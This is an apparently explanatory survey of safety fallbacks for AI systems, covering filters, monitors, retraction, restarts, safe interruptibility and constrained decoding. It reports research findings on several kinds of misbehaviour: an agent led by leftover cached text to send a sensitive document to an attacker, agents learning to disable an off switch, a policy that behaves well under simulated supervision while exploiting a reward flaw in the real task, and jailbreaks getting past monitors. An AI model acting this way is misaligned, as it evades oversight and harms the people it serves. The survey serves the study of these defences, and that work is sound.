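After the software deletes a failed attempt from the transcript, the server may still hold it in another form. As a language model reads, the server stores numbers computed from each token, called the *key-value cache*, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tests what happens when an application deletes a rejected branch from the transcript but keeps using the old cache.

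The researchers' agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved finance desk, but the rejected branch named an attacker's address instead. In 25 of 63 cases, the agent later sent the document to the attacker, although the new request did not contain that address. This never happened when the researchers rebuilt the cache from the remaining transcript. Replacing only the attacker's words in the cached text with neutral ones of the same length also prevented it in all 25 cases, so the meaning of the leftover text caused the error.

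Even when the leftover text only named a recipient and gave no command, the agent sent the document to that recipient in 7 of 21 cases. A prompt telling the model to distrust rejected content did not solve the problem. Of the seven models, two sent the document to the attacker in all nine of their cases, and three never did. The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache after the abort. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request are not affected, and Zhang and Yang could not tell what commercial providers' hidden caches do.

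Leftover text can also set off the monitor again. If a user of the Claude apps returns to Opus 5 after a handover, the safeguards may trigger another handover because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. The cause may also be something the user never typed, since the classifiers check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier chats.

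Researchers have paid much less attention to removing stored information than to collecting it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Most focused on how agents store and retrieve that information, and rollback was the rarest capability.

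## How a fallback changes what the model learns

A fallback that takes over during training changes the experience the task policy learns from. If the recovery policy brakes every time the corridor robot's task policy proposes full speed near the wall, the robot never crashes, so the task policy may never learn that its proposal was dangerous and may come to rely on the braking. Similarly, a language model that learns to retract harmful text could come to rely on retraction instead of learning not to write such text.

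### Which action gets the credit

After each step, the software records the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the task policy learns from these records. Thananjeyan and colleagues explain why it fails to record the action the robot carried out, braking, when the recovery policy has intervened. The task policy then learns what braking leads to, but nothing about full speed. If it already predicted that full speed would lead to high reward, it will keep proposing full speed, and the robot will keep driving up to the wall and stopping.

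Recovery RL therefore relabels the action in the task policy's records:

$$(s_t,\ a_t^{\text{rec}},\ r_t,\ s_{t+1})\ \longrightarrow\ (s_t,\ a_t^{\text{task}},\ r_t,\ s_{t+1}).$$

The safety critic and the recovery policy still learn from the action the robot carried out, because their training depends on what that action led to. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded at its task.

In the relabelled records, proposing full speed near the wall makes the robot stop. Stopping doesn't get it to the door, so training pushes the task policy toward another way there. But the policy does not learn that full speed would cause a crash. The better a fallback is at the task, the less the task policy learns to avoid needing it. If the fallback had steered the robot around the obstacle and on to the door, the task policy would have received the full reward for a dangerous proposal and had no reason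 to change it.

### When a learner should ignore interruptions

In other settings, designers want the agent to learn nothing from an override. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A more capable agent might learn to disable the off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

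Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of each action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

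Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best next action, so forced shutdowns in a place do not lower the value of going there. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took next, even if forced, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires the agent to sometimes escape interruption, so that it can keep trying every action in every state.

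Without relabelling, Recovery RL's task policy comes close to this ideal because it learns roughly as if nothing would override its actions. The ideal suits interruptions that aren't part of the task, but Recovery RL's overrides stay in place permanently, and a task policy that doesn't account for them makes no progress.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that one algorithm cannot easily handle both interruptions and actions that randomise its later moves. In one small grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what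 to record. If the software records the move the agent intended before the whisky changed it, Q-learning accounts for the whisky's effect and avoids it. Recovery RL changes its records in the same way.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a whole policy to raise its total reward could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt found that one such method, an evolution strategy, adapted to interruptions more thoroughly than Sarsa. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent and stopped it in the real task if it exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning kept exploiting the flaw in both, and the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable, although it received less reward, because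 it makes the flaw obvious.

### Training behind a filter that stays on

If the fallback will always be there, the designer wants the model to adapt to it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run. The filter must be perfect, which means it blocks every action that would leave the safe set and changes no others. Every safe policy then works exactly as before, and the agent carries out only safe actions, whatever it proposes. The best policy behind the filter therefore performs as well as the best safe policy without one, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

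The proof covers the actions carried out, not the proposals. Suppose the filter $\phi$ replaces an unsafe action $a$ with the best safe action $a^*$. The agent then receives

$$r(s,\phi(s,a))=r(s,a^*)=r(s,\phi(s,a^*)),$$

so it earns the same whether it proposes the safe action or the unsafe one. An agent can be optimal behind the filter and still propose a crash at every corner.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints this way. Its learning algorithm credits each proposal with the outcome of the filtered action, as relabelling does. The task reward contains no safety term. When the robot had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, it was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter.

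Adding a filter only after training works less well than training with one. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had simulated four-legged robots compete to reach a line, with an immediate loss for falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They trained some policies with a filter and others with four standard methods, then added the same filter to the second group for testing. When both robots had the same goal, adding the filter raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. When one robot attacked and the other defended, policies from three of the four methods won less often with the filter, by about 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. The policies trained with the filter won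 most often in both games.

### Taking the filter away

The opposite change, from training with a filter to acting without one, is more dangerous, as it was for most of the shielded policies in Snake. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a simple navigation task, where the filter changed each unsafe velocity to the nearest safe one. Some agents also received a penalty that grew with the size of the filter's correction. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test layouts.

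| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained with only the filter did almost perfectly until the researchers removed the filter, and then did worse than an agent that had never had one. The ordinary reward subtracted a point for each collision, so the unfiltered agent learned from hitting obstacles. The filtered agent probably did worse because it never hit any in training and so never learned from that penalty.

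The penalty removed most of this dependence. Training with the penalty alone worked nearly as well as training with both the penalty and the filter, so the filter's main benefit was preventing collisions during training. The filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. With these disturbances, the agent trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of tests without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the penalty alone.

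Such a penalty works only as well as the monitor that triggers it. In this task, the filter could calculate the distance to every obstacle, so the agent could avoid the penalty only by proposing safe velocities. If a monitor misses some violations, an agent can also avoid the penalty by learning to commit those, as the evolution strategy did with its supervisor.

### RLBF pays as much for a correction as for a clean answer

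RLBF trains a language model to delete a stated number of tokens, so the model issues the retraction itself. No outside component replaces its actions, and there is nothing to relabel. But the reward applies to the whole answer, including the harmful passage the model deleted. Unless the update excludes that passage, training can make it more likely, along with the correction, if the corrected answer scores above average for its request. Relabelling has much the same effect when the fallback completes the task.

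Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches the model to avoid violations as well as to correct them, but the rewards give it little reason to avoid them once it corrects well. A clean answer and a successful correction both earn 1, and a failed correction earns −0.2. If the model always retracts its violations and 95% of the corrections succeed, an answer that begins with a violation earns on average

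$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times(-0.2)=0.94.$$

Violating first lowers the expected reward by only 0.06. An uncorrected violation earns −1, which is 2 less than a clean answer earns. When every answer to a request is either clean or successfully corrected, they all earn 1, so none is above average and the reward does not favor the clean ones.

Training does push the model harder to avoid violations while it is still bad at detecting them, but this pressure fades as the fallback improves. Suppose the model retracts only half of its violations, with the same 95% success rate. An answer that begins with a violation then earns an average reward of $0.5\times0.94-0.5\times1=-0.03$, which is 1.03 less than a clean answer. If the model retracts 95% of its violations, the difference falls to about 0.16.

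Sel and colleagues describe an optional extra penalty for reproducing harmful passages from the fine-tuning examples. It would not apply to new violations that the model comes up with itself.

### How sure the model should be before it retracts

The rewards also imply a risk threshold, although nobody set one explicitly. Let $v$ be the probability that a passage the model has just written is a violation, and suppose that the rest of the answer is safe and that corrections always succeed. Retracting earns 1 if the passage was a violation and −0.5 if it was not. Keeping it earns −1 or 1. Retracting pays when

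$$v-0.5(1-v)\ >\ (1-v)-v,$$

which simplifies to $1.5v-0.5>1-2v$, or $v>3/7\approx0.43$.

For the chemistry answer, this is a rather high threshold. If the model estimates a 40% chance that its last sentence explains how to make a poison, keeping the sentence earns 0.2 on average and deleting it earns 0.1, so a model that maximised this reward would keep it. The threshold rises if corrections are unreliable, reaching about 0.52 when only half succeed. Recovery RL's thresholds were lower, but they applied to a discounted forecast of future violations, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

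To see how other rewards would change this, let a needless retraction cost $n$, a missed violation cost $m$ and a corrected violation earn $c$, with a clean answer still worth 1. The threshold is then

$$v^*=\frac{1+n}{1+n+m+c}.$$

The table applies this formula and also gives the cost of violating first when the model always retracts and 95% of corrections succeed.

| Rewards | Retract above | Cost of violating first |
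|---|---|---|
| As published ($n=0.5,\ m=1,\ c=1$) | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Needless retraction costs 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Missed violation costs 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Corrected violation earns 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Corrected violation earns 0.5, missed violation costs 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

A larger penalty for missed violations makes the model more likely to retract, but does not discourage violations that the model is likely to correct. Reducing the reward for corrections discourages these violations, but also makes the model less likely to retract. The last row avoids this trade-off. The threshold depends only on the sum of $m$ and $c$, so a designer can take half a point off the reward for corrected answers and add half a point to the penalty for missed violations without changing the threshold.

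Another option is to disable retraction in a random share of the training answers. If the model cannot retract in 10% of them, the expected penalty for violating first is $0.9\times0.06+0.1\times2\approx0.25$, about four times as much as before. A robot would crash in those runs, but a harmful draft does no damage if nobody reads it. No published work has tested either change in RLBF, and these calculations show only which behaviour earns the most reward, which may differ from what a model learns in limited training.

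### What happened when the researchers disabled retraction

Sel and colleagues tested a trained model while blocking it from producing the retraction tokens. The table gives attack success on ordinary harmful requests. The comparison figures match those for the smallest model in their main experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 24% |
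| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on inserted violations, retraction allowed | 14% |
| RLBF, retraction disabled | 18% |
| RLBF, retraction disabled only in the middle of the answer | 7% |
| RLBF, retraction allowed | 1% |

The model may rely heavily on its fallback. RLBF reduced attack success by 23 points, but 17 of those points disappeared when the model could not retract. The model apparently still begins harmful answers to nearly a fifth of the requests and then deletes almost all of those answers, as its rewards would suggest. The benefit of training with the reset token seems to depend less on the fallback, since the Llama model kept more than half of its improvement when resets became very rare. However, the two tests used different models and requests, and a few resets may still have occurred.

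The other reading is that RLBF added retraction to a model that was never good at preventing violations. Without its fallback, the navigation agent did worse than one that had never had a filter. The RLBF model without retraction still did slightly better than both the untreated model and the one trained by reinforcement learning without retraction. The second comparison is more informative because that model had no fallback to weaken its incentive to avoid violations, yet training reduced attack success by only 2 points. Prevention may have been hard to learn in this setup, with or without a fallback.

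The second reading fits these numbers a little better, but the test is not conclusive. Blocking the tokens puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training. After writing something harmful, it may continue because it cannot retract, or it may find another way to stop, so 18% only roughly indicates how often it starts a violation. There is also no matching figure for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. An attack success rate of 24% with retraction disabled would mean that reinforcement learning improved prevention, while 14% would mean that it made prevention worse.

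A more direct measurement would count violations in the full output, including the text the model deletes, at regular points during training. The critic already checks this text, so the count would add little computation. A second model should start from the same fine-tuned version and train on the same requests, but earn only 0.5 for a correction and lose 1.5 for a missed violation. If the original model relies on corrections because they lose it little reward, it should write more violations than the second model, and the gap should widen as its corrections improve. If both write violations equally often, the fallback has not weakened prevention, and the 18% mostly reflects how little this kind of training teaches a small model about avoiding harm in the first place.

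## Missed violations, false alarms and repeated restarts

A restart may produce a safe answer, but it may also produce an unsafe one that the monitor misses. Whether restarting is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the model answers the request unsafely, and that rate isn't available to the software in advance.

### Restarting until an answer passes

Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is unsafe. The monitor flags a share $d$ of unsafe attempts (its detection rate) and a share $f$ of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). An unsafe attempt occurs and passes with probability $p(1-d)$, and a safe one with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. If the software restarts until an attempt passes, and the attempts are independent, the reader gets an unsafe answer with probability

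$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The table applies this to a monitor with $d=0.90$ and $f=0.05$.

| Unsafe attempts | Rule | Unsafe answer | Safe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.10$ | Refuse at the first alarm | 1.0% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| | Restart once, then refuse | 1.1% | 97.0% | 1.8% |
| | Restart until one passes | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| $p=0.90$ | Refuse at the first alarm | 9% | 10% | 82% |
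| | Restart once, then refuse | 16% | 17% | 66% |
| | Restart until one passes | 49% | 51% | 0% |

When unsafe attempts are rare, restarting turns nearly all the refusals into safe answers and adds almost no risk. When 90% of attempts are unsafe, which is more typical of a successful jailbreak, a refusal is usually the right result, and unlimited restarts make an unsafe answer five times as likely.

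This is easier to see in odds. Among the attempts that pass, the odds of unsafe to safe are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

This monitor divides the odds of an unsafe output by 9.5, no matter how many times the software restarts. At $p=0.90$, the odds fall from 9:1 to roughly even. Reducing the unsafe share to 1% would require a detection rate of about 99.9%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the matching formula for problem solving, where a model writes several answers and submits one that a verifier accepts. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. With $N$ attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

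$$\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big),$$

which levels off at $a/s$. The restart formula is the remainder, $1-a/s$.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on this limit. Raising $f$ from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the 49% only to 53%, so a system that can restart can tolerate a strict monitor. Strictness does more harm when the system has only one attempt. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent with a single attempt fixed 32.5% of software issues, but only 25.1% when a verifier could reject its fix.

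The detection rate also depends on the model being monitored. Iyengar found that basic tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, but 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore measure the monitor's detection rate again.

### Alarms as evidence about the request

Suppose 90% of requests have $p=0.02$ and the other 10% have $p=0.90$. The same monitor flags 6.7% of attempts at the low-risk requests and 81.5% of attempts at the high-risk ones. After one alarm, the request has a 57% chance of being high-risk, and after two in a row, 94%. One restart therefore still has a fair chance of rescuing a harmless request, but a second would mostly benefit attackers.

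Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, saw this effect in programming tasks. Each model kept writing programs until one passed a limited set of tests, and the researchers then checked that program with a fuller set. The more attempts they allowed, the more often a wrong program passed the limited tests, because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving only the hard ones for later attempts. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. When the harm was large enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

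### Ten tries at the same request

The reset-token experiments allow a check on whether failures are independent. With random sampling, Llama answered 14.4% of harmful requests unsafely without the token and 2.8% with it. If every request carried the same risk, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten would be

$$1-(1-0.144)^{10}=79\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.028)^{10}=25\%.$$

Zhang and colleagues observed 66% and 16%, so the failures cluster on certain requests.

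Clustering limits what a malicious user gains by repeating a request, but it also makes restarts less useful. That is why choosing the safer of two answers helped the model without resets less than it would have if the attempts were independent. For the model with resets, one simple pattern could explain both the 2.8% and the 16%: 21% of requests fail 13% of the time, and the rest never fail. Under this pattern, a request that had failed once would fail again 13% of the time instead of 2.8%.

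Iyengar reports stronger clustering in mathematics. Llama-3-8B solved an average problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Verifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same answers. In another of Iyengar's datasets, a third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, the same procedure reduced that rate by a quarter. So using several monitors helps only if they tend to miss different violations.

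### When the second attempt differs from the first

The restart formula assumes that every attempt starts from the request alone. After a reset token, the model still sees its rejected draft, so the second attempt has its own probability of being unsafe, $p_2$. With one restart followed by refusal, and the same detection rate both times, the chance of an unsafe answer is

$$p(1-d)+A\,p_2(1-d),$$

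where $A$ is the chance of an alarm on the first attempt. At $p=0.90$, this is 16% if $p_2$ is also 0.90, but only 10% if the draft helps the model and $p_2$ falls to 0.10. The draft can also draw the model back towards the same harmful text.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes the second attempt different from the first. In this system, a small model drafts each step of an answer and a large model checks it, which is faster than having the large model write everything. An added small classifier scores the safety of each step from the large model's internal state. If the score is too low, the system deletes the step and inserts an instruction to check for harm and refuse if there is any. The small model then writes 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score.

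The table gives the average success of seven kinds of jailbreak and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each version refused.

| Version | Qwen3-32B: attacks | Qwen3-32B: refusals | DeepSeek-70B: attacks | DeepSeek-70B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% | 51% | 3% |
| Refuse at the first alarm | 1% | 73% | 2% | 64% |
| 20 alternatives, no added prompt | 44% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
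| One alternative, with the prompt | 27% | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| 20 alternatives, with the prompt | 7% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

Xu and colleagues argue that a jailbreak makes safe continuations rare without eliminating them. If each alternative is safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$, at least one of $K$ is safe with probability $1-(1-p_{\text{safe}})^K$. At 20%, twenty alternatives would almost always include a safe one. Yet without the added prompt, 44% of attacks on Qwen succeeded. The classifier must have raised an alarm in nearly all of these attacks, because only 1% succeeded when the model refused at the first alarm. For many attacks, then, either safe alternatives were extremely rare or the classifier failed to pick them out, and the prompt helped more than the extra samples did.

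Even the full system lets through more attacks than refusing does. One likely reason is that it keeps the best of the 20 alternatives even when none reaches the safety threshold. Refusing in that case might stop some of the remaining attacks.

The 73% refusal rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's average of 0.32 alarms per request for the full system on XSTest. At that average, at most about a third of the requests can have triggered an alarm, so refusing at the first alarm should not have led to many more refusals than that. Resampling may therefore save fewer harmless answers than the table suggests. When Xu and colleagues instead had a separate guard model check Qwen's complete answers and refuse the unsafe ones, attack success was 2% and the refusal rate 22%.

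Jailbreaks also slowed the system to 0.87 times the speed of the undefended model, because they triggered 3.81 alarms per request, or about 76 alternative steps. On ordinary questions, alarms were rare and the system ran about twice as fast as the undefended model.

### Small error rates in long answers

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of tokens, it stops

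$$1-0.9999^{2000}=18\%$$

of harmless 2,000-token answers, but only 2% of those with 200 tokens. To stop no more than 1% of the long answers, it could make only about one false flag in 200,000 tokens. This assumes that the errors are independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so false flags probably come in bunches and affect fewer answers.

Developers can avoid the assumption by measuring false alarms per answer. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set a monitor's threshold so that at most 1%, 5% or 10% of faultless answers raised any alarm. They tested monitors for a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself and never stops. At the 5% setting, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition on two models, but after it had begun on a third. A threshold chosen this way suits answers about as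 long as those in the calibration set. The monitor would probably raise more false alarms on longer answers.

Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms, but it delays the alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors of false claims at the same false-alarm rate. A detector that accumulated evidence over several tokens took 11 to 13 tokens to detect a false claim, compared with 31 for a simple token-by-token score and 18 for a better one. Accumulating evidence therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement.

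False alarms also make the model write much more text if it restarts at every alarm. Suppose each sentence of a 40-sentence answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the monitor from the first table checks every sentence. All 40 sentences pass in only 9% of attempts. If the software starts over at every alarm, the model writes about 173 sentences on average to produce an answer that passes. If it rewrites only the flagged sentence, the model writes about 42. If the sentences are independent, 4% of the finished answers contain a harmful sentence under either method.

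### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

Restarting from scratch can take exponentially more calls to the model than checking each step, as the output gets longer. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes random binary digits and has to produce $D$ zeros. Starting over until the whole string is right takes $D\cdot 2^D$ calls on average. Checking each digit with a perfect verifier as it appears, and regenerating only the wrong ones, takes an average of $2D$. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls against 40.

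*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves that the fastest method never has to go back more than one step if the software has exact values for the work each partial answer still needs. If the estimates contain independent random errors, the software can stay efficient by averaging repeated estimates. If an adversary chooses the errors, no method is efficient in every case, even when the errors are small relative to the true values. A jailbreak that causes the same monitor error every time is closer to the adversarial case.

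*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) contains the most relevant result for imperfect monitors. The verifier in the paper estimates a value $V$ for each prefix. In the simplest case, $V$ is the probability that ordinary generation from that prefix ends in an acceptable answer. StreamGuard's forecast of harm estimates roughly the opposite. If the values are exact, the software can sample each token with probability proportional to its ordinary probability times the value of the resulting prefix. The finished answers then have the same distribution as acceptable answers from the original model.

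Small errors in a verifier's estimates can add up. In one example, the model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and c is forbidden. The verifier always rejects c but overrates prefixes ending in a by 10%, so the model writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is barely noticeable in a short string, but after 10,000 letters the number of a's is nearly five standard deviations too high. No string breaks the rule, so the error reduces the variety of the answers but not their safety.

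In another example, the verifier's score arrives one token late, so it shows whether the previous token was a mistake but can't help choose the current one. The software can use the score only if it can go back to the previous token.

Their algorithm, VGB, therefore moves both ways. From a prefix $y$, it steps back one token or forward to a new token $t$ with probabilities proportional to

$$\text{back: } \hat V(y),\qquad\qquad \text{forward to } t\text{: } \pi(t\mid y)\,\hat V(y,t),$$

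where $\hat V$ is the estimated value and $\pi$ the model's ordinary probability. With exact values, the forward weights add up to the backward weight, so it goes back as often as forward. If the verifier has overrated the current prefix compared with its continuations, the algorithm is more likely to retreat.

The main theorem assumes that the estimate is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value for every prefix and that the software can check finished answers exactly. Under these conditions, VGB comes as close as desired to the correct distribution over answers of $H$ steps in about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. The basic version may stop in the middle of an answer and need about $H$ runs to produce a complete one, but a known modification removes this extra factor. $H^2$ is a million for an answer generated in steps of one token with 1,000 tokens,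 and 1,600 for an answer generated in steps of one sentence with 40 sentences.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for estimates that are accurate only on average, without an exact final check. After about $H^5$ moves, most acceptable answers are still reasonably likely to appear, but the theorem gives no useful bound on how many unacceptable ones also appear.

In experiments with letter strings, brackets and Python tests, VGB usually matched the intended distribution better than token-by-token selection did, but mostly used more compute. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to mathematics. Many search methods permanently discard partial solutions that get a low score, so a single scoring error can eliminate a correct one. Keeping earlier partial solutions available gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens.

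For harmful text, the exact final check is the hard condition to meet. With such a check, $d$ would be 1, so restarting until an answer passed would already be safe, and backtracking would only make it faster. If the final check is instead the monitor from the first table, the theorem can still apply, but "acceptable" then means "passes the monitor". VGB then produces the same mixture of answers as repeated restarts, and at $p=0.90$, 49% of those answers are unsafe.

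## Which guarantees hold for language models

VGB's guarantee depends on a final check that makes no mistakes. The safety argument for the corridor robot has conditions of its own, which can be written as five premises:

1. The state contains everything that matters for safety.
2. The monitor can recognise a violation.
3. The designer knows what each action leads to, or can at least bound it.
4. The fallback stays safe from every state in which it takes over.
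5. The switch happens before the harm.

The system stays safe however bad the task policy is, if all five conditions hold. If any fails, the proof no longer applies, though the method may still work well in practice.

### Harm that no single conversation contains

The corridor robot's position, heading and speed determine whether it can still stop. When the present situation isn't enough, engineers can add information to the state, as Heck and colleagues do with shields that record the risks an agent has already taken.

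A chatbot can fail to meet this premise even though its state includes the whole conversation, because a user can split a harmful request across several conversations. Suppose the recipe for a poison has four steps, each an ordinary laboratory procedure. The user asks about each step in a separate conversation, perhaps from different accounts or with different companies' chatbots. No conversation contains a violation, so even a perfect monitor of single conversations would approve all four. A provider could extend the state to all of an account's conversations, but that would reduce users' privacy, and the provider still wouldn't see conversations on the user's other accounts or with other companies' chatbots.

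An agent's transcript leaves out even more. Another program may have changed a file since the agent read it, and an agent restored to a point before it paid Bob has no record of the payment. Developers can fill some of these gaps by keeping records outside the transcript. For example, a monitor that limits each payment to $999 will still let an agent send $9,990 in ten payments unless the monitor also tracks the total.

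### Recognising a violation

Harmful text is harder to define than a collision, so the monitor is usually a trained classifier. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses such a classifier to steer a model's hidden states towards a region the classifier has learned to label safe, and states that this gives no worst-case guarantee. The training data are finite, while the range of possible texts is enormous. The model can also produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the classifier labels safe.

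Testing can't fully close this gap. If a monitor catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen violations, its miss rate on violations of that kind is probably below 0.1%. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one kind of harmful text that the monitor misses. Robust guarantees in control cover an adversary because engineers can put limits on the disturbance, but there is no comparable limit on the ways to phrase something harmful.

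For agents, whether a guarantee holds depends on the rule. A program can check exactly whether an account balance has fallen below a limit or whether a file outside a permitted folder has changed. Whether an email reveals something confidential depends on its meaning, so monitoring for this is difficult for the same reason as in chat.

### Known tokens and unknown consequences

Text generation meets the premise about transitions exactly. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats each step as deterministic. The software can also read the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, whereas a shield usually lacks this information about the agent it protects.

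Nobody has a reliable model of the text's effects, such as what a child will do after reading that they need a bowl. When an agent opens a website, the site can return anything, including text containing new instructions for the agent. A shield robust to every possible web page would have to block almost everything.

Developers can do better by restricting the agent's permissions, which limits some of the consequences even when nobody can predict what the page will contain. For example, an agent without permission to make payments can't make one.

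### A fallback that works in time

A chatbot can fall back on a refusal that its developers wrote in advance. Because they can check this text before it is used, it is the closest counterpart to the simple controller in Simplex. A new answer from the same model is not an equivalent fallback, as the AutoDAN attacks on the reset token showed. A refusal can be wrong for a user in crisis, so the developers need more than one prepared text and a way to choose between them.

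An agent may have no safe way to stop partway through a task. For example, an agent halfway through replacing a website's files has to finish the job or restore the backup, and either can fail.

The corridor robot has to brake slightly early, but a chat service can hold each passage back until the monitor has checked it. The monitor has even more time to check hidden reasoning, as long as the software doesn't show it to anyone or act on it. An agent's outbox can also hold back many actions, though not all, until the monitor has checked them.

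A chat service that holds text back and has a suitable refusal ready can meet the premises about transitions, fallback and timing. The remaining problems are that the state is missing information and that harm is difficult to recognise. Neither problem arises if the rule is only about the characters in the output.

### Rules that a program can check

Suppose an agent makes payments by writing a command that contains a recipient from an approved list and a whole number of dollars with at most three digits. A short program can check whether a finished command follows this format. *Constrained decoding* enforces the format while the model writes. Before each token, the software computes a *mask* that gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero. Once the model has written "500", for example, the mask blocks a fourth digit. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*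 (2026) lists several libraries that do this, including Outlines and XGrammar.

Let $L$ be the set of valid outputs and $x$ the text so far. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule, which allows a token $v$ when

$$\text{there is some text } y \text{ such that } x\,v\,y\in L,$$

and allows the model to stop only when $x$ itself is in $L$. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a prefix *completable* if it has at least one valid completion. Completable prefixes make up the safe set, and the proof is the same as for a classical shield.

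All five premises hold here. The rule depends only on the text, a program recognises every violation, and the transitions are exact. A valid completion always exists, and the mask acts before the model writes the token. The guarantee therefore covers every prompt, including jailbreaks, as long as the software computes the mask correctly.

Unlike in ordinary chat, stopping early can itself break the rule, because half a payment command is invalid. With a length limit, the model can reach a point where no valid ending fits. If an answer may have at most 20 tokens and the shortest valid ending takes 5, the model has to begin the ending by the sixteenth token. The basic mask doesn't count tokens, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that its guarantee does not cover whether the output ever finishes. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) solves this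 by working backwards from the final token to find the states from which a valid ending still fits. The mask then permits only tokens that lead to such a state.

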